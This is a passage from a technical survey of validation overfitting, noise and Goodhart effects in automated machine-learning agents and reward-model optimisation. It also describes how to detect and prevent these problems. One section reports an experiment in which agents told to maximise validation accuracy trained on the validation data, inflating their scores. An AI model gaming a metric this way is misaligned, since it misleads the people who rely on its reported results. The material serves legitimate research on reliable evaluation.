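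Toledo and colleagues interpreted the gap as overfitting, and their longer runs seemed to support this. Over 90 hours, the agents' validation results kept improving, while the best agent's medal rate peaked at about 53% and then fell. But they also say that validation scores predict test scores imperfectly because the samples are finite, which is a form of noise. Some of the 9-to-13-point gap is also selection bias on the test set. Choosing the program with the best test score partly selects for luck on the test set, and medals depend on the same score, so no agent without access to the test scores could gain the full amount.

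The two problems need different treatment. If the programs had adapted to particular validation examples, a longer search on the same examples would make things worse, but if the scores were merely unreliable, better measurement would let the search continue. In these experiments, each program split the data and calculated its own validation score, so two programs' scores could differ because of their splits or scoring bugs as well as their quality.

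Many of the same researchers returned to the question in March 2026 with AIRA2, the evolutionary agent described earlier. Hambardzumyan and colleagues took scoring out of the agent's hands:

1. Before the search, they split the labelled data at random, with 80% for training, 10% for guiding the search and 10% for choosing the winner. Every program in every run used the same split.
2. The agent could see the labels only for the training part.
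3. When the agent submitted a program, a separate process ran it, scored it on the search part and returned only the score.
4. At the end, the system chose the program that scored best on the last 10%, which had played no part in the search. The competition's test set then gave the final result.

The agent ran for 72 hours on 30 competitions, three times each, with this protocol and without it. Without it, the agent again made its own splits and reported its own scores. The results are percentile ranks on Kaggle's leaderboards, so a score of 70 means the agent placed ahead of about 70% of the human entries.

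| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the protocol | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

The paper's text reports gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 points at 72 hours. The differences given here come from the paper's main results table, which is the better source because it also gives the uncertainty of each score. Both sets of figures support a large benefit, which the agent achieved even though the protocol removed a fifth of its training data.

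Without the protocol, the agent stopped improving after 24 hours. The 0.5-point fall in the table is too small to show that it got worse, because the standard error is about 4.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise caused the decline in the earlier work, not memorisation of the validation data. Their best evidence is that AIRA2's test results kept improving as the search went on, even when the final program was chosen by its score on the search data. If AIRA2 had adapted its programs to those data, the test results should have got steadily worse. Choosing on the untouched 10% was only marginally better, and even choosing the program with the best test score would have added only about 4 points.

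This is good evidence that AIRA2 overfitted little under the new protocol. It is weaker evidence about what went wrong before, because the protocol changed the splits, the visibility of the labels, the scoring code and the final choice all at once. Hiding the labels makes memorisation harder, so an agent that used to memorise them would also have improved. A run with fixed splits and outside scoring but visible labels would help separate the explanations.

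"Noise" here includes both lucky splits, which average out over many runs, and bugs like the false perfect score, which don't. Each competition also had only three runs, whereas Toledo and colleagues had advised at least 10 and preferably 20, because rankings of agents could change with fewer. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that true overfitting may become a problem once agents have more compute. Under either explanation, the practical advice for someone setting up an agent today is to fix the data split and keep the scoring away from the agent.

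### What the remedies cost

Using a fixed split takes a little work at the start and leaves less data for training. AIRA2's final programs were trained without 20% of the available data because the researchers didn't retrain them on all of it. A fixed split also has the same quirks throughout the search, and an agent that uses it hundreds of times may start to fit them.

Paired comparisons take almost no extra work. The company saves the filter's output for each validation message, and the agent looks only at messages where the old and new filters differ. Suppose the old filter makes 15 mistakes in 1,000 messages and the new one makes 7. If the agent treats these as two separate samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time between equally good filters. But if both filters get the same 5 messages wrong, they differ on 12 messages, and the new filter is right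 on 10 of them. Two equally good filters would split 12 messages at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time. Pairing removes the noise from some messages being harder than others, but not the seed noise from training each filter.

To check whether a gain is seed noise, the agent has to rerun programs, but it needs fewer runs if it repeats only the apparent winners. In *AutoScientists*, agents accept a gain of more than two standard deviations immediately, while a smaller gain must appear again in a second run with a new seed. Once they have three pairs of runs, they estimate the noise from reruns they would have made anyway. If the current best program's recorded score is accurate, a useless edit passes this rule about 26% of the time, compared with 50% under the simple rule of accepting any apparent gain. The rule requires one extra run for each small apparent gain.

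An agent should estimate the size of a winner's gain from new runs only, because including the score that made it the winner keeps some of the original luck in the estimate. More repetition helps, but slowly. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, running 33 tasks three times instead of once reduced the smallest gain the researchers could reliably detect from 25 percentage points to 14. In Prime Intellect's speedrun experiments, one agent used 31 runs to support a result of 2,950 steps.

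Requiring a minimum margin of improvement takes no extra runs, and contests often combine a margin with repeated runs. Parameter Golf requires *record submissions* to show an improvement of at least 0.005 nats, with enough runs to reach a significance level of 1%. But a margin also rejects small real gains. If an agent requires an improvement of two standard deviations on a single run, it will reject a real gain of one standard deviation 84% of the time. Ten such gains could add up to more than the gain from any single edit the agent finds.

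Stricter rules can slow a search down. *PACE* tested several statistical rules for accepting edits, and all of them accepted fewer than one edit per run, which kept out the false gains. But in Hu and Tang's study, none of the stricter rules did better overall than keeping the version with the best score. On the question-sorting task, a standard significance test left the two models 7.4 and 12.3 points behind that simple rule, because its 16 questions were too few for most real gains to pass.

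It therefore makes sense to require less evidence for keeping a change than for claiming an improvement afterwards. The robot researchers' loop promoted a new version if it passed at least three more validation attempts than the current one and was no less safe. A useless change would meet that three-attempt margin about 28% of the time. The researchers based their claims on tasks that had played no part in promotion.

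A lenient loop collects some useless and harmful edits, so the last remedy is to remove the kept changes one at a time. Prime Intellect did this for all the main programs its agents produced. The removals took about 5% of all runs and led to the 20-step improvement mentioned earlier, although they may not account for all of it, because the agent retuned some settings at the same time. Keller Jordan, who created the contest, had reminded the company to check the noise and prune early, which it found useful.

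The number of runs depends on how certain the agent needs to be. With 20 kept changes and 16 runs for each version, it would need 336 runs, or 28 hours at five minutes each. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes a procedure that needs fewer runs, for an agent that tunes spacecraft-control programs. The agent first measures the seed noise and checks its best program on several seeds. It then returns each changed setting to its default, one at a time, and runs the program once for each. It uses a second seed only if the first result is unclear.

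Removing one change at a time can mislead if two changes have the same effect. For example, two edits to the spam filter might both prevent memorisation. Removing either one alone then makes no difference, so both look useless. But deleting both would lose a real gain. The agent should delete one and measure the program again before it decides about the other.

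## Reusing one validation set many times

The spam-filter agent scores every edit on the same 1,000 validation messages. If those messages happen to include unusually many fake parcel notices, an edit that catches such notices will score higher than it would on typical mail, and the agent will keep it and build on it. After several hundred edits, the filter may work much better on these messages than on next month's mail. This is **validation overfitting**, in which gains on the validation set come from its particular examples and don't carry over to fresh data. Retraining the filter with other seeds won't reveal the problem, because every rerun is scored on the same messages.

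### A guarantee for models chosen in advance

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper about scoring machine-learning contests, start from a simpler case, in which someone writes down all the models before seeing any score. For a single model, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its accuracy on n random examples differs from its true accuracy by more than ε:

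chance of an error above ε ≤ 2 × e^(−2ε²n)

With k models, the chance that at least one score is wrong by more than ε can't exceed the sum of the k separate chances. This step is the union bound, and it gives

chance that any of the k errors is above ε ≤ 2k × e^(−2ε²n)

Setting the right-hand side to a tolerable risk δ and solving for ε gives the margin of error:

ε = √( ln(2k ÷ δ) ÷ (2n) )

With 1,000 validation messages and a 5% risk, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for one filter, 6.4 for 100 filters and 9.4 for a million. The margins are wide because Hoeffding's inequality holds for filters of any accuracy, but they grow very slowly with the number of filters. They hold for all the filters at once, including whichever one scores best, so they already allow for selection bias.

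### What changes when each edit depends on earlier scores

In an edit loop, the agent chooses its second filter after seeing the first filter's score, which depends on the validation messages. So the second filter is not independent of those messages, and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to it.

One way to repair the argument is to apply the union bound to every filter the agent might have produced. Accuracy on 1,000 messages can take 1,001 values. If the agent would react differently to each value, there are 1,001 possible second filters, about a million possible third ones, and so on. By the 100th edit, the margin is about 59 percentage points, which makes the guarantee useless.

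A real agent would not react differently to 98.4% and 98.5%, so this count is very pessimistic. But Blum and Hardt show that someone who uses the scores cleverly can do real damage without learning anything about the task. Suppose half of the 1,000 messages are spam. The attack works like this:

1. Make 400 lists of random guesses, each labelling all 1,000 messages by coin flip.
2. Submit each list and note its score. The scores will be around 50%, typically off by 1.6 points in either direction.
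3. Throw away the lists that scored below 50%. The remaining 200 or so will average about 51.3%.
4. For each message, take a majority vote of the remaining lists.

The vote will get about 64% of the validation messages right, because the lists' small advantages add up while their errors partly cancel. It will still do no better than chance on new mail. The luckiest single list would score only about 55% on the validation messages, so most of the false gain comes from using the scores to combine the lists.

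In general, the false gain grows in proportion to √(k ÷ n). Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a contest with 12,000 hidden labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. The attacker did not need to know which 4,000 these were. The final submission scored well above chance on them and at chance on the other 8,000.

An honest analyst can make the same mistake. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generated 20,000 examples with 10,000 features each and labelled them at random, so no feature could predict the label. They used half the examples for training and half for validation. As a seemingly sensible precaution, their simulated analyst kept only features that were correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, then combined the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on both halves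 but 50% on fresh data.

### The reusable holdout

Both failures depend on how much the scores reveal about the validation set, so one remedy is to reveal less. Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the validation data. When the analyst submits a model:

1. Thresholdout computes the model's accuracy on the training data and on the validation data.
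2. If the two are close, it returns the *training* accuracy. The analyst learns only that the model does about as well on both.
3. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the validation accuracy with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The threshold is also slightly random, so the analyst can't find its exact value by trial and error. In the experiment with meaningless labels, a threshold of 4 points stopped the analyst from overfitting. When 20 of the features were weakly informative, the analyst still found a good classifier.

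In theory, the number of questions a validation set can reliably answer grows exponentially with its size, provided few of them reveal overfitting. But to guarantee with 95% confidence that 100 answers are all within 10 points of the truth, the theorem requires about 1.4 million validation examples, even with the smallest budget for questions that reveal overfitting. Dwork and colleagues did not intend people to use the theorem's constants directly, and their own experiment used looser settings than the proof requires.

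Thresholdout also works less well for models that score much higher on training data than on new data. The image classifiers of Zhang and colleagues scored over 10 points higher on training images than on test images. That gap would exceed a 4-point threshold almost every time, so an agent working on such models would soon use up its budget.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, is closer to what an edit loop already does. It compares each new model's score with the best so far. If the new score is better by at least a set margin, the Ladder reports it, rounded to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, so the participant can't tell whether the model was slightly worse or much worse.

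This makes the counting argument much more favourable. With a margin of one percentage point, the best accuracy can improve at most about 100 times, however many models the participant submits. To describe everything the participant has learned, it is enough to list when the improvements happened and what the scores were. The Ladder's error is at most roughly proportional to

(ln(k × n) ÷ n)^(1/3)

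so the number of submissions k enters only through its logarithm, whereas the attack on exact scores grows with √k. The Ladder gives up some information in return. Earlier researchers had shown that, under a standard assumption in cryptography, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² questions chosen in this way. The Ladder avoids that limit because it promises only to track the best score, not to score every model.

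A second version of the Ladder sets the margin automatically, at one standard error of the difference between the new model and the best one so far on the same examples. Blum and Hardt tried it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The rankings hardly changed, and the few swaps among the top ten were not statistically significant. Because that contest had shown little overfitting, this result is evidence that the Ladder does little harm; the evidence that it helps comes from the simulated attack.

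*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can itself allow severe overfitting when the validation sample is small. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a leaderboard needs proportionally more validation data when a participant has several accounts. The same would apply if a company ran ten agents, gave each its own Ladder, and let them share what they learned.

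Blum and Hardt suggest that the Ladder may also explain why overfitting is often mild in practice, since people who check only whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following it. Autoresearch's rule for keeping edits is similar, though it has no fixed margin. But its agent also sees the exact score of every edit it discards, and can use those scores to choose the next edit.

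### Why heavily used benchmarks have held up

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and the larger ImageNet, two image collections that had guided image-recognition research for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures closely, including the instructions to the people who labelled the images. Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

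Newer models lost less accuracy on the new test sets than older ones did. This is evidence against the explanation that researchers had spent years fitting their models to the old test images. Newer models came out of more rounds of tuning on those images, so they should have lost more if that explanation were right. On CIFAR-10, the best model fell from 98.4% on the old test set to 95.5% on the new one, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point of progress on the old test set corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. The ranking of the models barely changed.

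Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest of their candidate images, the models' scores almost exactly matched their original ImageNet scores. Their comparison could not detect overfitting that affected every model equally, but there is no obvious reason why older models would have overfit as much as newer ones. These results are mostly reassuring for an agent, which uses scores to rank programs, but less so for anyone who quotes the winning score as an estimate of future accuracy.

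Kaggle contests avoid the problem of harder images because Kaggle splits each test set at random. Participants see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, and their scores on the private part decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) compared the two scores in 120 contests, looking most closely at the 34 that used plain accuracy. Public and private scores agreed closely in all but one of those 34, and the organisers of that contest confirmed that the split had not been properly random.

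Among the top 10% of submissions, two more contests stood out. One had a public test set of only 90 examples. The other had about 4,000 examples in total, but they were brain recordings from seven people, so the effective sample was tiny. In the busiest contests, the gaps among top submissions were at most about one percentage point. These gaps were still larger than chance alone would produce, especially among the best submissions, so there may have been a little overfitting. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) also found that public and private scores generally move together, with considerable variation.

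Many Kaggle datasets are large, but one of the busiest contests, on speech recognition, received 24,263 submissions and had only 3,171 public test examples. Even there, the top public scores, if anything, understated the private ones. This evidence may not carry over to agents, though, because the submissions came from many teams, which mostly learned from their own scores, while an agent that makes 700 edits sees all 700 scores. Kaggle also limits how often people can resubmit, and an edit loop normally has no such limit.

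### Overtuning

A difference between validation and test scores does not necessarily mean that the search chose badly. If every version of the spam filter does one point worse on the test messages, the agent will still pick the right version. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, therefore measure something else. They study automatic searches over a program's settings, such as the learning rate, and ask whether the search replaced a version with one that was truly worse. They call this overtuning. An invented example:

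| Version kept | Validation error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.0% | 4.2% |
| After edit 8 | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| After edit 31 | 2.2% | 3.3% |

The final validation-test gap is 1.1 points. The overtuning is 0.3 points, the difference between the final test error and the best test error of any version the agent had kept. The search had at one point gained 1.2 points over the baseline, so it lost a quarter of that gain.

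Schneider and colleagues reanalysed data from seven earlier studies, leaving out the 38.5% of runs in which the search hardly improved the test score. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of their progress. But in about 10%, the chosen settings were worse than the first ones tried. One study had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half of the runs.

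Almost all of these searches picked settings at random or from a fixed grid, so later choices did not depend on earlier scores. The damage came from noise and selection, as in the previous section. An adaptive search, which uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, could add to it. Schneider and colleagues describe a comparison on 64 datasets between random search and Bayesian optimisation, which is adaptive. Bayesian optimisation had larger gaps between validation and test scores, and the gaps grew with the number of attempts, but its final test results were slightly better. An older study of 17 datasets found no significant link between the gap and the number of attempts.

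They also describe a study of 118 datasets in which drawing a new validation split for each attempt improved the results, but reserving extra data for the final choice made them worse. AIRA2 used a fixed split and reserved extra data for the final choice, and its results improved greatly, but its other changes could have outweighed the harm from the fixed split.

### Validation-test gaps in agents' runs

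FML-bench, the comparison of six research agents on 18 tasks described earlier, also recorded each run's validation-test gap. Zou and colleagues calculated this gap as the absolute difference between the winning program's improvement on the validation data and its improvement on the test data, using the same scale as before.

| Agent | Average test improvement | Average validation-test gap |
|---|---|---|
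| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Autoresearch | 0.192 | 0.033 |
| AIDE | 0.178 | 0.027 |
| OpenEvolve (evolutionary search) | 0.151 | 0.045 |
| The AI Scientist, version 1 | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| AIRA (tree search) | 0.132 | 0.040 |

For autoresearch, the gap was on average about a sixth of the improvement, but this ratio differed greatly between two groups of tasks. On the nine tasks where many edits helped, autoresearch improved the test score by 0.349 and had a gap of 0.044. On the nine where most edits failed, it improved the score by 0.035 and had a gap of 0.023, so the validation score was a much poorer guide to its progress on those tasks.

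These gaps give only a rough upper limit on validation overfitting, because other things contribute to them. The figures ignore direction, so a program that did better than expected on the test data also adds to the average. Some tasks deliberately test on a different kind of data. In one, the colours of handwritten digits are a useful clue in training but misleading in the test. Noise also contributes, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues attributed the decline in earlier Kaggle agents to it.

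### Can a strategy fit into 32 tokens?

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, suggest why agents overfit less than the theory allows. A good training recipe is usually short. It might name a type of network, an optimizer and a few settings, and an expert could follow it without seeing the validation data. A program whose score depends on the quirks of 5,000 particular images would need a much longer description.

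People can't forget what they have learned from a validation set, but a researcher can start a fresh agent that knows nothing about an earlier run. Bertran and colleagues used this to test their explanation with three agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus:

1. An explorer edits a training program in a loop like autoresearch's. It sees the validation score of each edit, but not the validation examples.
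2. Whenever the explorer sets a new record, a compressor reads its notes and code and describes the strategy in at most 64 tokens, and again in at most 32.
3. A reproducer receives only this description, the training data and some basic starter code, and trains its own model.

If the reproducer's validation score came within 5% of the explorer's, or beat it, they counted the record as reproduced.

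| Task | Validation examples | Records reproduced from 32 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting income from census data | 50,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Classifying synthetic gene data | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Judging the sentiment of film reviews | 20,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | 5,000 | 4 of 4 |
| Modelling Wikipedia text | 5 million tokens | 5 of 5 |
| Generating images (CIFAR-100) | 5,000 | 5 of 5 |
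| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 25,000 | 5 of 7 |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 photographs | 5,000 | 7 of 8 |

The total is 38 of 41, the same as with 64 tokens. The researchers kept shortening the description of one language model with about 30 non-standard design choices. Performance held steady down to 16 tokens and dropped sharply at 8, when the description lost the batch size and two details of the network.

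A 32-token message is too short to encode the validation set. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it carries at most about 530 bits, while the labels of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images can take up to about 16,600. The formal guarantee is still weak, because it must allow for every possible 32-token message. With 5,000 validation examples, its margin is about 20 percentage points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this bound is loose and rely on the experiment instead.

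The 5% criterion is also easy to meet on some tasks. On film reviews, other reproducers given an empty description scored 91.1% on average. The best explorers reached about 94%, so an empty description would probably have passed. Census income is similar. The result is more informative on the gene data, where reproducers with an empty description scored 62% and the explorer reached about 75% in a related experiment.

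### An agent that hears only "better" or "not better"

In the related experiment, Bertran and colleagues told the explorer after each edit only whether the new model had beaten the best so far. This one-bit version of the Ladder reveals less than Blum and Hardt's, which also reports the new score. On held-out data, explorers with one-bit feedback matched or slightly beat those with numerical scores on all eight tasks, across three runs per task, so the agents apparently made little use of the exact numbers.

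One-bit feedback also gives a usable guarantee. Bertran and colleagues fixed a budget of 50 edits and 7 improvements before each run, and allowed a 5% risk that any of the guarantees would fail, divided equally among the seven improvements. For the j-th improvement, the margin is

εⱼ = √( ln(2 × Nⱼ ÷ δⱼ) ÷ (2n) )

where δⱼ is 0.05 ÷ 7, or about 0.0071, and Nⱼ is the number of different feedback sequences that could have led there. With n = 5,000:

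- **First improvement.** The first model always counts as an improvement because it has nothing to beat. There is only one possible sequence, so N₁ = 1 and the margin is √(5.63 ÷ 10,000), or 2.4 percentage points.
- **Seventh improvement.** The other six improvements could have come at any of the remaining 49 edits. The number of ways to choose 6 from 49 is 13,983,816, as in a lottery. The margin is √(22.1 ÷ 10,000), or 4.7 points.

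Allowing for fourteen million possible histories therefore only doubles the margin. If the explorer had seen exact accuracies, the same counting would have given a margin of about 21 points by the 50th edit.

The margins shrink further for accurate models, whose scores vary less. On the five classification tasks, a tighter version of the bound gave margins between 0.6 and 2.5 points, and the actual validation-test gaps were between 0.0 and 1.9 points. Some later models' ranges did not overlap those of earlier ones, which shows that the agent had made real progress. The company's validation set is too small to show progress this way. If its filter scored 98.5% on 1,000 messages at the seventh improvement, the tighter bound would guarantee a true accuracy of only 94.4%.

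### When the agent can see the validation data

If short descriptions work because ordinary strategies are simple, they should fail when an agent's score depends on particular validation examples. Bertran and colleagues tested this by making overfitting easy. They let explorers read the validation examples and labels, and told them to "maximize validation accuracy at all costs". On several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. For CIFAR-10, they cut the set from 5,000 images to 200 and corrupted 10% of the labels.

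The explorers soon began training on the validation data. Some added it to the training set, and others fine-tuned their finished models on it. Of 102 records, 38 had validation scores more than 10% better than their scores on held-out data.

Reproducers then tried to match each record from a description of up to 128 tokens, without access to the validation data. They fell more than 5% short on all 38 seriously overfitted records. They also fell that far short on 6 of the other 64, which were false alarms.

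Training on the validation data is a crude form of overfitting, and this success may not extend to subtler forms. A record with a 9% gap counted as honest here, and an agent that gained two points by slowly adapting to the validation scores could pass. An alarm can also mean that the description omitted something important, as probably happened in the three ordinary runs that failed. Anyone with a spare test set could score the model on it and find large gaps more directly. Reproduction is more useful when there are no labelled examples to spare, because it compares two scores on the validation set the agent already used.

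### What the guarantee leaves out

The counting argument assumes that the agent can learn about the validation set only through the permitted feedback. But a language model may have seen a public dataset, or discussions of it, in its own pretraining. In that case it could use remembered answers without their passing through the 32 tokens or the one-bit replies. (Memorised answers also come up in the Quran recitation study, which a later section covers.)

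Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to think this did not happen much. The explorers improved gradually instead of starting with their best model, and the reproducers did worse when the descriptions became very short. Neither rules out a small amount of memorisation, and several of the datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, are among the best known in machine learning. The researchers suggest repeating the test on data collected after the model's training ended.

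The one-bit guarantee also does not cover the explorers that saw numerical scores. When a reproducer matches one of those explorers, the bound applies to the reproducer's model, and the match is only indirect evidence about the explorer's model. A company that wants the guarantee for the filter it will use has to give one-bit feedback from the first edit. It must also fix the number of edits and improvements beforehand, because choosing them after seeing the results invalidates the calculation.

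## Checking that the metric stands for the goal

Suppose the company labels a million validation messages instead of 1,000. For 100 filters chosen in advance, the margin of error shrinks from 6.4 percentage points to 0.2, and overfitting is no longer much of a worry. The agent can still choose the wrong filter. Two invented candidates make these mistakes per 1,000 messages:

| | Scams let in | Invoices blocked | Accuracy | Cost to the company |
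|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 12 | 3 | 98.5% | 42 |
| Filter B | 4 | 9 | 98.7% | 94 |

The last column counts a blocked invoice as ten times as bad as a scam that gets through. Accuracy counts the two errors equally, so the agent picks Filter B, and more messages only make it more confident in that choice. A held-out test set won't reveal the mistake either if the company scores it by accuracy.

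### Four ways a metric and a goal can part

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, which often occur together.

In the *regressional* variant, the metric equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high score also tends to select for a high error. Suppose the people who labelled the company's mail dislike newsletters and marked most of them as spam, although their colleagues want to read them. Every filter's score then depends partly on how closely it matches the labellers' dislike of newsletters, and having the same people label a million more messages would not remove this error.

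If the goal and the error are independent and both normally distributed, the expected gain in the goal follows from a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*:

expected gain in the goal = gain on the metric × variance of the goal ÷ (variance of the goal + variance of the error)

Both gains are relative to the average candidate. If the goal and the error have equal variance, the fraction is one half, and an edit that gains 2 on the metric should gain about 1 in the goal. If the error has three times the variance of the goal, the same edit should gain 0.5. Hu and Tang's formula for lucky seeds has the same form. An agent can average away seed noise by running the program again, but not the newsletter error, because it recurs on every run.

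*Regressional* error is nevertheless the easiest of the four to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends "just use Bayes", which here means shrinking each measured gain by the fraction in the formula. If all edits have the same error variance, shrinking changes the forecast but not the choice, because the edit with the highest score still has the highest expected gain. The choice can change if some scores are less trustworthy than others. For example, a gain from an edit that changes how the filter treats newsletters should be shrunk more than an equal gain from a better learning rate.

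In the *extremal* variant, selection pushes programs into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant use underfitting as a machine-learning example, in which someone fits a straight line to data from a range where the true curve is almost straight, then selects candidates from far outside that range, where the curve bends. Gao and colleagues give an example from language models, in which a scoring model that learned only from examples where longer answers were better may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after extra length has stopped helping. According to *Embedded Agency*, extremal error is harder to anticipate than regressional error because the change can be sharp and come with little warning.

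The *causal* variant occurs when someone changes the metric without changing whatever made it a good sign of the goal. Suppose staff complain less when the spam filter is better, so the company uses the number of complaints as its score. Hiding the "report a mistake" button will reduce complaints without preventing any mistakes. Answer length can fail in the same way. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative.

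In the *adversarial* variant, somebody with different aims responds to the metric. Spammers learn which messages get through and rewrite theirs to match, so the clues the filter relied on stop predicting spam. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where a reward creates the problem, as in the (possibly untrue) story that people in colonial India bred cobras because the British authorities paid for dead ones. Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 that their models were too weak for adversarial behaviour and warned that their results might not hold once models were capable of it. Coding agents now are, as the next section describes.

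### How far to push an imperfect score

Gao and colleagues measured how strongly one can select answers by a reward model's score before the score becomes an unreliable proxy for their quality. A reward model is a language model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, so that it can score answers in people's place. Human judgments are expensive, so the researchers used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the "true" judge. They had it compare pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models on those comparisons, and then selected answers by the smaller models' scores.

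One method was best-of-n selection, in which a language model writes n answers and the small reward model picks its favourite. To describe how far this moves the output from what the model would ordinarily write, Gao and colleagues use the distance

d = √(ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n)

The distance grows slowly. It is 1.2 for 10 answers, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. They found that the true reward, relative to an unselected answer, follows

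true reward = d × (a − b × d)

where a and b depend on the small reward model. The reward rises at first, peaks at d = a ÷ 2b, and then falls, even while the small model's own score keeps rising. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2:

| Answers to choose from | Distance d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |

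Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. When they trained the language model by reinforcement learning instead, the curve was d × (a − b × ln d), which also rises and then falls.

Regressional error alone can't produce such a peak, because under the formula given earlier, a higher score always predicts a higher true value, though the true value rises by less than the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to the extremal variant, since the more heavily answers are selected, the less they look like those the reward model learned from. Larger reward models and more comparisons both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance.

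They also tried a common precaution, penalizing the model for moving far from the original. In their setup, this worked much like stopping early, and the true reward at any given distance was no better than without the penalty. Periodically replacing the reward model looks more promising. Splitting a reinforcement-learning run into k stages, each with a new reward model, would add b × d × ln k to the final true reward if a and b stay the same in each stage and the distances add up. This gain is calculated from the fitted curve, and they did not test it.

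*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same type of curve in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether too much selection does harm or is merely wasted depends on the tail of the metric's error distribution, meaning how common extreme errors are. Suppose that most edits have scoring errors of about one point, but one in 500 triggers a quirk that adds 20 points. An agent that tries ten edits will probably never trigger the quirk, but an agent that tries 5,000 will trigger it about ten times, and those edits will have the highest scores in its log.

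In September 2026, researchers worked out how the safe amount of selection depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, start from a simple model in which the true quality of possible answers is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. They prove that

gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

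Here M is the number of comparisons, p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt, and K is the maximum allowed distance from the original model (roughly d² in the earlier notation). Once K exceeds the logarithm, more selection can't raise this limit on the gain, and the risk of over-optimisation grows.

Their experiment used a judge with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each number of comparisons, M, they looked for the peak true reward. With the smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks and ln M explained 99.0%, so the data hardly separate the two. Growth in proportion to √M or M fitted far worse. More data therefore raises the peak, but very slowly. If the peak were proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by about 40%.

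None of these experiments involved searching over programs, so they don't show how many edits an agent should make. They are relevant to an edit loop because they show that the score can keep improving well after performance on the goal has started to get worse, and an agent can't tell from the score alone when this happens.

### Does a lower loss mean a more useful model?

A language model's validation loss measures how well the model predicts text, while users want correct answers and working code. Pachocki argues that the loss is nonetheless closely connected to those goals. In his view, most other methods in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to predict (or, equivalently, compress) a very large amount of text.

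In the losses OpenAI has published, lower loss has gone with greater capability over a wide range. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's held-out code and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the data, which show the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since February 2026. The models' abilities also improved remarkably that year.

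But the same data contain long periods in which ability improved while loss barely changed. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. As with GPT-4o and o3, nearly all the progress between them came from later training and from the shift to models that reason step by step before answering. This reasoning doesn't lower the loss, because the loss measures the model's predictions before any reasoning takes place.

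OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The held-out dataset is also small. It consists of code, and critics have suggested that training on more code could explain part of the recent fall.

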